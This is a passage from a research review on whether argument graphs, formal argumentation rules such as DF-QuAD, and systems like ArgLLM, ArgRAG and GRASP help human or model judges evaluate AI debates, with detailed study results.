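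But readers with a higher need for cognition also had a larger rise in under-trust. The graph seems to have made them more suspicious of all explanations, including correct ones. Suspicion helps someone check a single explanation that may be wrong, but becoming equally suspicious of both sides doesn't help a debate judge choose between them.

### Graphs against well-organised text

Most studies that favour graphs compare them with plain paragraphs. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also tested two other formats. In the study, 125 undergraduates checked AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary step-by-step text, and a second read a graph that ran from left to right, with boxes for quantities and links for the operations between them. A third group read text with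 colour-coded numbers and buttons to move from step to step, and a fourth read lines of simple code.

Graph readers judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, and readers of ordinary text 73.5%. When a solution was wrong, graph readers found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, and ordinary-text readers 66.1%. Readers of interactive text scored 80.6% and 79.3% on the same two measures, and the differences among the three interactive formats, including the graph, weren't significant. All three had a summary of the problem and consistent colours, which the ordinary text lacked, so the graph's links may account for little of its lead.

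The accuracy figures also need care because nine of every ten solutions contained a deliberate error. Somebody who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. Finding the faulty step is a better measure because it is harder to get right by guessing. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

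Graphionale is stronger evidence on this point because its text had headings, bullet points and the same content as the graph, yet people still did better with the graph on hard verbal questions. The two studies agree that people can use a graph to find a faulty step in a closed problem. They differ on whether well-formatted prose works nearly as well.

### Reading a map and making one

A debate judge normally reads a graph that someone else made, but many of the best-known results on argument mapping come from students who drew their own maps.

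Evidence from studies of reading is modest. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010), 400 undergraduates had ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map. Map readers remembered more of the argument but did no better on comprehension.

The 2013 paper repeated the comparison with 131 students and an argument of 30 claims. In a lecture hall, students who read the map scored 7.97 out of 28 for recall, against 5.80 for those who read the text. Among students who read alone in a booth, the scores were 6.18 for the map and 4.29 for the text. The test may have favoured the map a little. It gave students a claim followed by "Because" or "But" and asked for the missing reason or objection, and the arrows on an argument map are labelled with similar words.

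The comprehension test was closer to what a judge does. Students had to decide whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the main claim. This requires following links, since an objection to an objection supports the main claim, as debater A's remark about the inspectors does in the pump debate. Map readers did no better than text readers, although the task should have favoured them. They scored 6.58 in the lecture hall and 6.54 in the booths, while text readers scored 7.08 and 7.44. The differences weren't significant, and guessing would give 6, so neither group understood the argument well. Dwyer and colleagues suspect that students who expected a test had simply memorised the claims, and that one lecture was too little training. Both explanations are plausible, and both are a problem for anyone planning to show graphs to untrained judges.

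Their second experiment, with 286 students and an argument about the biological causes of aggression, varied the size of the argument and tested recall twice.

| Size of argument | When tested | Text (out of 24) | Map (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims | Immediately | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| 30 claims | A week later | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| 50 claims | Immediately | 5.26 | 6.47 |
| 50 claims | A week later | 3.94 | 4.05 |

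After a week, the map's advantage was no longer significant. The researchers had also expected maps to help more with larger arguments, where there is more to keep track of. The advantage was, if anything, smaller for them, though the difference between sizes wasn't significant. Judges usually decide soon after reading, so the result on argument size matters more to them than whether the advantage lasts a week.

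Ready-made diagrams help readers slightly when the text is not an argument. In *Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024), people answered 97.7% of factual questions correctly with a machine-made mind map and 94.3% with the original text, a difference of about three answers on a set of at most 100 questions.

A larger body of evidence concerns concept maps, whose boxes hold concepts instead of claims. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) breaks down a 2017 meta-analysis by Schroeder and colleagues. Across 142 comparisons, students who made maps outperformed their comparison groups by 0.72 standard deviations, and students who studied ready-made maps outperformed theirs by 0.43. Some of the apparent benefit of making maps may come from comparing it with less effective activities. In 32 of the 75 map-making comparisons, the other students had a lecture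 or discussion, and there the gap was 1.05. Where the other students read a text, the advantage was 0.33 for making a map (only five comparisons, and not significant) and 0.29 for studying one (39 comparisons).

The figure of 0.29 comes closest to the situation of a judge who only reads. It would put an average map reader ahead of about 61% of text readers. But it estimates how well people learn subject matter, not how well they judge who is right, and Dwyer and colleagues point out that many concept maps don't present an argument.

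Courses in which students make argument maps report much larger gains. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a textbook chapter that favours the method, cites van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) for a gain of around 0.8 standard deviations from intensive courses, more than twice the effect of a typical critical-thinking course. Cullen and colleagues are more cautious about the earlier research because many studies had no control group and most used a critical-thinking test with poor reliability. When students took both that test and the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, their gains on the LSAT section were a third as large.

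In Cullen and colleagues' study, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They worked in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback. Their LSAT scores rose by 2.6 questions, compared with 0.5 for 56 comparison students, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students' essays higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding.

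The students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, and the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of intensive teaching. When they published, they were running a series of laboratory experiments in which some people learned argument analysis from diagrams and others from prose.

Two smaller studies compared mapping with another way of organising an argument. In Dwyer and colleagues' third experiment, 136 students read an argument and then filled in 12 missing claims on either a map or an indented outline, or wrote a summary. Recall averaged 9.42 out of 24 for the map, 7.76 for the outline and 4.84 for the summary. The map and the outline both beat the summary, but the difference between them wasn't significant. The researchers concluded that the hierarchy probably mattered more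 than the drawing. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* describes an eight-week course for 81 students, who were split between mapping, outlining and a control group. The mapping and outlining groups each beat the control group on some critical-thinking skills, but did not differ significantly from each other. The groups averaged 27 students, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for maps.

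### What carries over to judging a debate

Graphionale's result on hard verbal questions is the best reason to expect a graph to help a human judge, because participants had to read someone else's argument and decide whether to believe it, and some of the arguments were for wrong answers. The benefit also appeared without long training, at least among people who like to think hard.

But the graphs in that experiment set out one model's reasons for one answer, and any objections in them came from that same model. In a debate, an opponent chooses the objections and has an interest in how the graph represents them. The two sides may disagree about whether a claim attacks the conclusion or only one of the reasons for it. Hahn and colleagues note that even neutral analysts may find different structures in the same text. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making the map first and writing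 the prose from it, which isn't possible for someone who starts from a transcript.

The puzzles also gave readers everything they needed to check a premise, whereas in many debate experiments, including the New York University ones, the judge can't see the source. A debater who misreports a hidden story makes the same kind of error as an explanation that misdescribes a picture, and graph readers were worse at correcting errors on the visual puzzles. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants could look at the picture again and a debate judge can't look at the story. But a graph of a debate about a hidden text would probably need to show the quotations behind its premises. Otherwise, the judge may check the links and trust the premises without checking them.

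Size is the other worry, since a graph ought to help most with long exchanges. In Dwyer and colleagues' data, 50 claims were too many for students to take in within 15 minutes in either format. Folding branches away might help, and Graphionale's users rated it the most useful of the four features they were asked about. But it also lets a judge reach a verdict without opening the branch that holds the decisive objection.

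Judges could draw the map themselves while they read. This might bring some of the benefits of the mapping courses, but Cullen and colleagues' students needed a semester of weekly practice and feedback. That much training could be practical for a project that employs the same few judges for months, but not for one that hires crowdworkers to read a single debate for ten minutes.

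## Turning a model debate into an argumentation framework and computing the answer

A program can compute a verdict from a claim graph without anyone having to read it. Since 2024, several groups have built systems in which a language model supplies the claims and links, and a fixed formula calculates how well the main claim holds up. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the process into four stages. First, the system forms the arguments and decides how they relate. Second, it gives them scores or an order of preference. Third, a formal rule computes which arguments stand, or how strongly. Fourth, the system turns the result into an answer, often by checking whether the main claim's strength reaches 0.5.

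The formal rule is arithmetic, so the same graph always gives the same result. Mistakes come from the claims, links and scores that a model supplies, or from the choice of rule.

### From text to scored claims

If the debate already exists as prose, the system has to extract the graph. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) use a language model to do this in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*. In their example, the Greens say that a carbon tax reduces CO2 emissions and that its revenue can pay for renewable energy. Conservatives reply that the tax raises costs for households and firms. In the graph, the revenue claim supports the emissions claim, and the cost claim attacks it.

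That attack link is questionable. A tax can raise household bills and still cut emissions, so the conservatives are objecting to the policy, not the statement about CO2. But a formula applied to this graph will lower the emissions claim's score because of the objection about bills.

The simplest way to score a claim is to ask a language model for a number. Alfano and colleagues also use the probabilities the model assigned to its output words to gauge its confidence. Han and colleagues ask for two numbers, one for whether the claim is valid and one for whether it bears on its target. With separate scores, the cost claim could be rated highly plausible but only weakly linked to emissions. On six collections of real debates and discussions, Han and colleagues' system was right 78.4% of the time with separate scores and 76.7% with a single combined score.

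When several models each produce a graph, the graphs must be merged. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) combines two arguments if they are similar in meaning and both support, or both attack, the same claim. The merged argument can take the average of their base scores, so an attack that one model scored at 0.2 and another at 0.7 gets 0.45. Without merging, the same point would count twice, which a debater could use to inflate a score.

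### Dung's attack graph and the grounded extension

The oldest rule in use comes from a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. Dung's graph contains only claims and attacks, with no support links or scores. A set of claims defends a claim if, for every attacker of that claim, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The grounded extension is the set reached by starting with an empty set, adding every claim that the current set defends, and repeating until nothing changes. Claims with no attackers enter in the first round because they need no defence.

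In the pump debate, claim 3 (the inspection found the seal intact) attacks claim 1 (the pump failed because its seal was worn), and claim 4 (the inspectors looked only at the outer face) attacks claim 3. Claims 2 and 4 have no attackers, so they enter the accepted set first. Claim 1 enters next, because claim 4 attacks its only attacker. Claim 3 never enters, and debater A wins.

Now suppose debater B adds claim 5, "The report includes measurements of the inner face", which attacks claim 4. Claims 2 and 5 enter first, then claim 3. Claim 1 is left out, so B wins. In a chain like this one, whoever makes the last attack wins, however weak that attack is. If two claims attack each other and no other claim attacks either of them, neither enters.

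Mutual attacks are common when sources contradict each other, so Han and colleagues let only the more credible source attack the less credible one. One of their test questions asks whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A model that read five retrieved passages wrongly answered yes. One passage was a headline describing a burn, while another, from the body of the same report, attributed the injury to a tear caused by vomiting. A scoring model gave the body text a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body text attacked the headline, and the grounded extension excluded the headline. The first model then received the same passages with their scores and a list of the accepted ones, and it correctly answered no.

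The rule often excluded no passages, though. When the system retrieved ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained all ten for 73% of questions in one dataset, 82% in another and 94% in a third.

### DF-QuAD: how strongly a claim stands

Most of the systems built on language models use graded rules, which give each claim a final strength between 0 and 1. The best known is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debates", which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. For any claim, it uses these quantities:

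- b is the claim's base score.
- a₁, a₂ and so on are the final strengths of the claims that attack it.
- p₁, p₂ and so on are the final strengths of the claims that support it.
- g is the combined term: g = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…
- s is the claim's final strength.

If a claim has no attackers, or no supporters, the missing product counts as 1. Strong attackers push the first product towards 0, which makes g negative, and strong supporters push the second product towards 0, which makes g positive. The last step moves the claim away from its base score by a fraction g of the available room:

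- if g is positive or zero, s = b + (1 − b) × g
- if g is negative, s = b − b × |g|

The program starts with claims that have no supporters or attackers, whose strength is simply their base score, and works up to the root.

Suppose a judge starts the pump debate with no opinion, so claim 1 has a base score of 0.5. The judge gives 0.3 to claim 2, because the log shows only the seal's age, and 0.8 to claim 3. Before debater A replies, the combined term is (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.3) = 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The root's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the verdict is that the seal did not cause the failure.

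Debater A's reply, claim 4, weakens claim 3, and the result depends on how much the judge believes the reply.

| Graph | Final strength of claim 3 | Combined term for the root | Final strength of the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 1 to 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Claim 4 added, base score 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 − 0.70 = −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Claim 4 added, base score 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06 | 0.53 |

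With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict flips at a base score somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7 for claim 4. A language model asked twice for its confidence could easily give scores that far apart. Close verdicts are therefore only as reliable as the base scores, even if the final numbers look precise.

The choice of rule can also affect the result. Under DF-QuAD, once a claim has an attacker of strength 1, the first product is 0 and further attackers change nothing. Another rule, quadratic energy, avoids this by adding strengths. It subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' to get E, and uses E² / (1 + E²) as the fraction of the room to move. For the first row of the table, E is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, the fraction is 0.2, and the root falls only to 0.40.

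The two rules can also disagree about who wins. Suppose a root has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and two attackers of strength 0.5. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into 0.75, which is less than 0.8, so the root rises to about 0.53. Quadratic energy adds them up to 1.0, so the root falls to about 0.48. Which result is right depends on whether two mediocre objections should outweigh one good reason, and that question has no general answer.

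### ArgLLM: a model argues both sides of a claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built the system that most later work starts from. ArgLLM, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, decides whether a single claim is true:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It can decline if it finds no convincing argument.
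2. In a deeper version, the model does the same for each of those two arguments, which gives a tree of seven nodes including the claim.
3. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, according to how compelling a case it makes for or against its parent. The main claim starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
4. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the main claim, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

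Freedman and colleagues turned three sets of questions into true-or-false claims and tested 500 from each, half of them true. The table shows accuracy for the version with one argument on each side.

| Source of the claims | Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ArgLLM, model's own starting score | ArgLLM, starting score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
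| Multi-step general knowledge (StrategyQA) | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

Freedman and colleagues describe this as comparable accuracy with better explanations, and the fifth column supports that description. But the last column shows that accuracy dropped by 7 to 9 points when the answer depended on the arguments alone, so much of ArgLLM's accuracy came from the model's judgment of the claim before it had read any arguments. In one of their illustrations, ArgLLM considers the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. It gives 0.85 to the argument for the claim and 0.70 to the argument against, and arrives at 0.75 for the claim itself. With a neutral starting score, those two arguments would give only 0.575.

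Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own system, whose arguments come from the viewpoints of the people in the debate. Replacing the model's initial estimate with 0.5 lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 74.7%. The graph improved the initial estimate most when that estimate was close to 0.5. When the model was at least 80% confident in either direction, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. ArgLLM, with a neutral start, was right in about 65% of these debates, compared with 74% for the same language model answering directly from the text.

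The main benefit Freedman and colleagues claim is that people can inspect and contest a verdict. A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer, but ArgLLM computes its answer arithmetically from its graph. In one case the system wrongly called a claim false because it had scored a fallacious opposing argument at 0.9. A user who notices the fallacy can lower the score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. Users can also delete a link and recompute, as Jin and colleagues do to find the most influential arguments. Removing the inspection claim from the three-claim pump graph raises the root from 0.25 to 0.65.

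Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD that make such corrections predictable. An argument counts in favour of the root if the path between them contains an even number of attacks, as with claim 4 in the pump debate. Raising the base score of such an argument, or adding a new one, never lowers the root's strength. Doing the same with an argument against the root never raises it. These guarantees cover only the direction of the change, and they hold even when the user is wrong about the fallacy. Freedman and colleagues had yet to test ArgLLM with human users.

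In ArgLLM, one model writes both sides and scores its own arguments, so no debate takes place and neither side is trying to win. If strong models competed for a verdict, a weaker judge would have to score their arguments, and the debaters would have a reason to write whatever that judge overrates.

### ArgRAG: retrieved documents as arguments

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, take their arguments from documents instead. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching relevant passages and giving them to a language model along with the question. ArgRAG uses the model only to label how the passages relate:

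1. A search program fetches the five or ten passages that best match the claim.
2. The claim and every passage get a base score of 0.5.
3. The model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program drops the irrelevant ones.
4. The model then lists pairs of passages that support or contradict each other. Each pair gets a link in both directions.
5. Because these links form loops, there is no bottom layer to start from. The program applies quadratic energy repeatedly until the strengths settle, and accepts the claim if it ends at 0.5 or more.

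If every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG uses the model's own answer. With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages, ArgRAG was right on 89.8% of claims in a public health dataset. The same model scored 83.8% without passages and 67.0% with ordinary RAG. On claims by US presidential candidates, where the passages came from Reddit and were often misleading, ArgRAG scored 80.4%, the model without passages 72.5% and ordinary RAG 71.6%. Links between passages improved accuracy, especially on the political claims, and different formulas gave similar accuracy. Using the search program's relevance scores as base scores made the results worse, which suggests that a passage on the right topic is not necessarily reliable.

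Every passage starts with the same base score, so the verdict depends entirely on the labels. A user can change a label or a base score. In an example with two supporting passages and one contradicting passage, Zhu and colleagues lower the base score of one supporting passage to 0.1 because of the quality of the study behind it and raise that of the contradicting passage to 0.9. The claim's score falls to 0.46, and the system now rejects it. ArgRAG treats each passage as a single argument, even if it contains statements on both sides.

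ArgRAG's accuracy advantage disappeared when Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three other fact-checking datasets, using five and ten passages. ArgRAG did worse than ordinary RAG in all six tests, by 3 to 16 points. Ordinary RAG was a weak baseline in the 2025 experiment, where it did worse than using no passages at all. A formula for weighing conflicting passages helps less when the model already handles them well.

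### GRASP: agreement between judges

*GRASP* instead addresses the problem that model judges often disagree with each other. Five language models wrote 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 motions, such as whether police should need a warrant to search people. In each of 50 debates, the models wrote 40 arguments independently. In each of the other 250, they wrote 20 arguments over ten turns. Six other models then judged the debates in two ways.

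For direct ranking, a judge read all the arguments and put them in order. For GRASP, the judge saw only two arguments at a time, without the motion, and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly one attacked the other. It did this for every ordered pair, which means 380 scores for 20 arguments and 1,560 for 40. A formula then turned the scores into a ranking. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program updates it repeatedly until it settles at

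strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

Here, an argument's attack is the sum of its attackers' strengths, each multiplied by its attack score. Its defence is a similar sum over the arguments that attack those attackers.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half the pairs are reversed. With direct ranking, average agreement between judges was 0.34 for the independent arguments and 0.31 for the debates in turns. With GRASP, it was 0.62 and 0.63. On average, two judges ordered roughly a third of the pairs differently under direct ranking and about a fifth under GRASP. One argument for requiring warrants ranked between 5th and 20th under direct ranking, but with GRASP it ranked first for five judges and second for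 the sixth.

According to the paper, GRASP measures structural sufficiency. An argument is structurally sufficient if the graph contains an attack on each of its attackers, so an argument with no attackers is sufficient. Truth, style and objections that nobody made don't affect the result. This definition is more lenient than the grounded extension. After debater B adds claim 5 to the pump debate, claim 1 is still structurally sufficient because claim 4 attacks claim 3, even though claim 5 has undermined claim 4. GRASP's formula is stricter than the definition here. If every attack scores 1, claim 1 ends at 0.63 and claim 3 at 1.07.

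Explaining structural sufficiency to the judges and asking them to rank by it directly didn't produce the same agreement. It raised tau to 0.39 for the independent arguments but lowered it to 0.06 for the turn-based debates. The improvement therefore comes from scoring pairs and using a formula for the rest.

But judges can agree and still be wrong. Six judges who ranked arguments by word count would agree perfectly without learning which side was right, and models can share the same mistake. GRASP's motions are policy questions with no answer key, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rankings the judges agreed on were better. Those rankings were almost the reverse of a ranking by total attack received (the correlation was about −0.96), so an argument did well mainly by attracting few strong attacks, and a false claim that no one challenged would do very well.

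Some evidence suggests that the attack scores make sense. The researchers took 152 pairs of human-written points and counterpoints from a debating website and tested whether the models' scores would recover the pairs. Real counterpoints got an average attack score of 0.76 against their targets, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the same page. The real counterpoint was the strongest attacker only 23% of the time but among the top five 67% of the time. Judges also differed widely in how many attacks they saw. In one debate, some gave a score above zero to at least 95% of the argument pairs and others to only 50% to 65%. Under a rule such as Dung's, which needs a yes or no for each attack, those judges could end up with very different graphs.

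GRASP scores don't predict which side people find more convincing either. The researchers applied the formula to online debates in which readers had voted on which side argued more convincingly. In the 5,717 test debates, the side with the higher total score won the vote 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. The correlation between the score difference and the vote margin was −0.009.

The paper takes this as support for the idea that structural strength and persuasiveness are different. Readers can respond to tone, examples and their own prior opinions, none of which the formula includes. But poor graphs would produce the same result. In this test, a smaller language model built to spot contradictions between sentences scored the attacks instead of the six judges from the main experiment, and simpler formulas applied to its graphs also did no better than chance. Independence from persuasiveness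 also doesn't make a score useful for oversight, since a random number would be independent of it too. Showing that the score favours the truth would require running GRASP on debates where one side is known to be right.

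## Language-model judges on graphs and on prose

A language model reads a claim graph as text, so the benefits of boxes and arrows may not carry over to model judges. Writing down which claim answers which might help a model that can't work this out from prose, provided it can read the links, but adds little for a model that already can.

### Whether models find the structure by themselves

Sanayei and colleagues removed the links from human-made debate graphs and had models rank the remaining list of arguments from strongest to weakest, taking into account the attacks and supports between them. They compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, a forerunner of the DF-QuAD formula, computed from the full graph.

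Nineteen of the debates came from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and averaged 13 arguments each. The other three were the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors argue over a murder trial. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024 and far behind current models.

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. With a plain prompt, the average was 0.11. The best prompt gave the model three worked examples and instructions to discuss each argument, write out the links as an adjacency list and then rank the arguments. It raised the average to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play.

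The adjacency lists also allowed a direct test of whether the models had found the links. A link counted as correct only if the model had both ends and the type right. Precision is the share of a model's links that were in the human graph, and recall is the share of the human graph's links that the model found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are.

| Debate | Arguments | Correlation, plain prompt | Correlation, prompt with three examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
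|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 | about 0.7 | about 0.7 | 0.71 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, Act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The last three columns are for the prompt with three examples. In debates of about a dozen arguments, the models found roughly seven links in ten. In the longer acts, they found just over half, and about half of the links they listed were wrong. Without examples, F1 was 0.31 on DebatePedia and 0.36 on the play. Some of the improvement must come from learning the notation, since Command R+ went from 0.09 to 0.72 on DebatePedia, and with a single example it produced no valid list for the play.

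The models also relied on the order of the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments in each debate five times without changing the links between them and tested Llama 3 70B again. With the best prompt, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Order is a useful clue. For example, in a DebatePedia debate about random breath tests for drivers, a rule that joined each argument to the one before it would find four of the seven links.

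The rankings are harder to interpret than the links, because the formula ignores the arguments' content. Every argument starts at 0.5, and only the links change its score. In the breath-test debate, one argument cites a report by the US Centers for Disease Control, which found 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes in states with checkpoints. Another attacks it on the grounds that habitual drunk drivers don't respond to deterrence. The attack halves the first argument's score to 0.25, the lowest in the debate, even though it doesn't contradict the figure. The highest score, 0.75, goes to an argument that testing doesn't necessarily reduce drunk driving, because it has a supporter and no attackers. A model that gave more weight to the crash figures would get a lower correlation. The correlations therefore measure how closely a model imitates the formula, and a low one doesn't prove that the model's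 judgment is poor.

Memorisation may weaken even the comparison with human graphs. The script of a famous play was probably in the training data of every model tested, and Sanayei and colleagues suspect that worked examples can prompt a model to reproduce memorised text.

Conversations that nobody has divided into arguments are harder still. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, gave models excerpts from the BBC programme *Question Time*, Reddit discussions of the 2016 US presidential debates and transcripts of a mystery game. The models had to pick out the argumentative passages as well as link them. The configuration with the best precision, Qwen2.5 14B with five examples, had these results for links:

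| Source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| *Question Time* | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Reddit | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mystery game | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Once a model had paired two passages correctly, it was nearly always right about support and usually right about attack. Models had more difficulty finding the pairs. They mostly joined neighbouring passages and missed links between distant ones, which are the links a graph is supposed to help with. These figures understate what a good judge could do, because the models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters and a link was counted as wrong if the model had extracted either passage badly.

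Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the wording of the prompt still affects their labels. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 and found that OpenAI's did better than Llama and DeepSeek. Asking the same question in several wordings and taking a vote improved accuracy and F1 by 2% to 8%. Alfano and colleagues found that models asked directly for labels tended to rely on surface wording. Almost 18% of the attacks these models reported were between two arguments by the same person. Using the models' word probabilities as well reduced this to about 7%.

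Because models miss links in prose, a graph with the correct links could help them. But a program that extracts the graph usually relies on the same kind of model, so it may omit the same links the judge would have missed. A second model can check for some errors. In Bąba and Chudziak (2026), *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, a model reviewing argument graphs caught nearly every structural defect, such as a loop of claims that support each other. It also wrongly flagged almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input. Bąba and Chudziak recommend running an ordinary program first, because it finds loops exactly and faster. But such a program can't tell whether an objection is attached to the wrong claim, because the graph can still be well formed.

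A model might also judge prose well without identifying the links between its claims. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to rate 631 debate speeches of about 600 words on average, each already rated by 15 people. Some of the models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Because the models rated whether each text was a good opening speech, the result shows that models can form a human-like impression of a long argument, but not that they can tell which of two opponents is right.

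### The closest direct comparison

Han and colleagues come closest to testing the same arguments with and without a graph. They used 2,186 yes/no cases from six collections of debates and discussions. Three collections contain debates (online, Chinese-language, and live with an audience vote), and the question is which side won. In the other three, the question is whether a Reddit reply changed the original poster's mind, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, or how a discussion about deleting a Wikipedia article ended. They removed explicit statements of the outcome from every text.

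For each case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one argument from each main speaker's viewpoint, for or against the proposed answer (depth 1). It then wrote two more arguments for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking a depth-1 argument (depth 2). Several methods decided the case from these arguments. Other methods answered from the original debate, some of them using Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

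| Method | What it works from | Accuracy at depth 1 | Accuracy at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct answer | Original debate | 74.38% | no graph |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Original debate | 75.62% | no graph |
| Majority of five answers | Original debate | 76.44% | no graph |
| Perplexity Decider, direct answer | Original debate | 76.99% | no graph |
| ArgLLM | Its own arguments for and against | 65.69% | 64.64% |
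| Vote of the speakers' positions | First layer of arguments | 71.82% | 71.82% |
| Text judge | Argument texts | 75.07% | 73.92% |
| Graph judge | Argument texts, links, scores and a first estimate of the answer | 74.84% | 75.07% |
| Judge with acceptance labels | Arguments, credibility scores and the grounded extension | 75.48% | 75.39% |
| Formula (weighted DF-QuAD) | Same graph, scores and first estimate | 78.32% | 78.41% |

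For the methods with no graph, the first accuracy column simply holds their single result.

The text judge and the graph judge were almost equally accurate. At depth 1, the text judge was right in 5 more cases out of 2,186, and at depth 2, the graph judge was right in 25 more. Whether the 25-case gap is more than luck depends on how often the two judges disagreed. If they gave different verdicts in 10% of cases, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to about 29. If they disagreed in only 5%, that limit would be about 20, and the gap would be statistically significant. Even then, the graph would have helped only at depth 2, where there were about three times as many arguments. This would fit the idea that links help with larger debates, but a single reversal between two small gaps is weak evidence for it.

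Besides the links, the graph judge had the advantage of a score for each argument, a weight for each link and Perplexity Decider's estimate of the answer. A judge that always copied that estimate would have been right 76.99% of the time, or in 42 more cases than the graph judge at depth 2. On balance, then, the graph judge's departures from the estimate made it less accurate. The experiment can't show whether the links, the scores or the amount of material caused this.

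The formula produced 73 more correct verdicts than the graph judge did from the same graph at depth 2. But it too depends heavily on the first estimate, as the variations on the depth-2 system show.

| Change to the complete system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.41% |
| One combined score for each argument and its link | 76.72% |
| Perplexity Decider supplies every score | 76.53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplies the first estimate | 75.30% |
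| First estimate fixed at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| First estimate fixed at 0.5, and one combined score | 72.37% |

With the first estimate fixed at 0.5, the formula is about as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the debate directly. The fairest measure of what the graph adds is the difference in accuracy between each first estimate and the verdict the formula builds on it. The arguments raise accuracy from 76.99% to 78.41% (31 cases) when Perplexity Decider makes the first estimate, and from 74.38% to 75.30% (20 cases) when DeepSeek-V4-Flash does. Both gains come from applying the formula to the graph, without a model judge.

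The Wikipedia cases make the differences look smaller than they are. They account for 500 of the 2,186 cases, and every method that read them directly was right at least 97% of the time. This is presumably because the participants state their votes and the outcome usually follows those votes. Without the Wikipedia cases, the complete system scores 72.7%, Perplexity Decider 70.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.6%. On the audience-vote debates, the complete system and Perplexity Decider both scored 60%, and the formula's depth made almost no difference.

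The text judge in this comparison read a list of arguments that a model had written from the speakers' viewpoints, and the model could add reasons of its own. The graph judge read the same list with links between the arguments. So neither judge read a debate transcript or a graph extracted from one, the two formats that matter for AI debate. ArgLLM, which doesn't use the speakers' viewpoints, did far worse, which suggests that the source of the arguments matters more than whether a judge can see how they connect.

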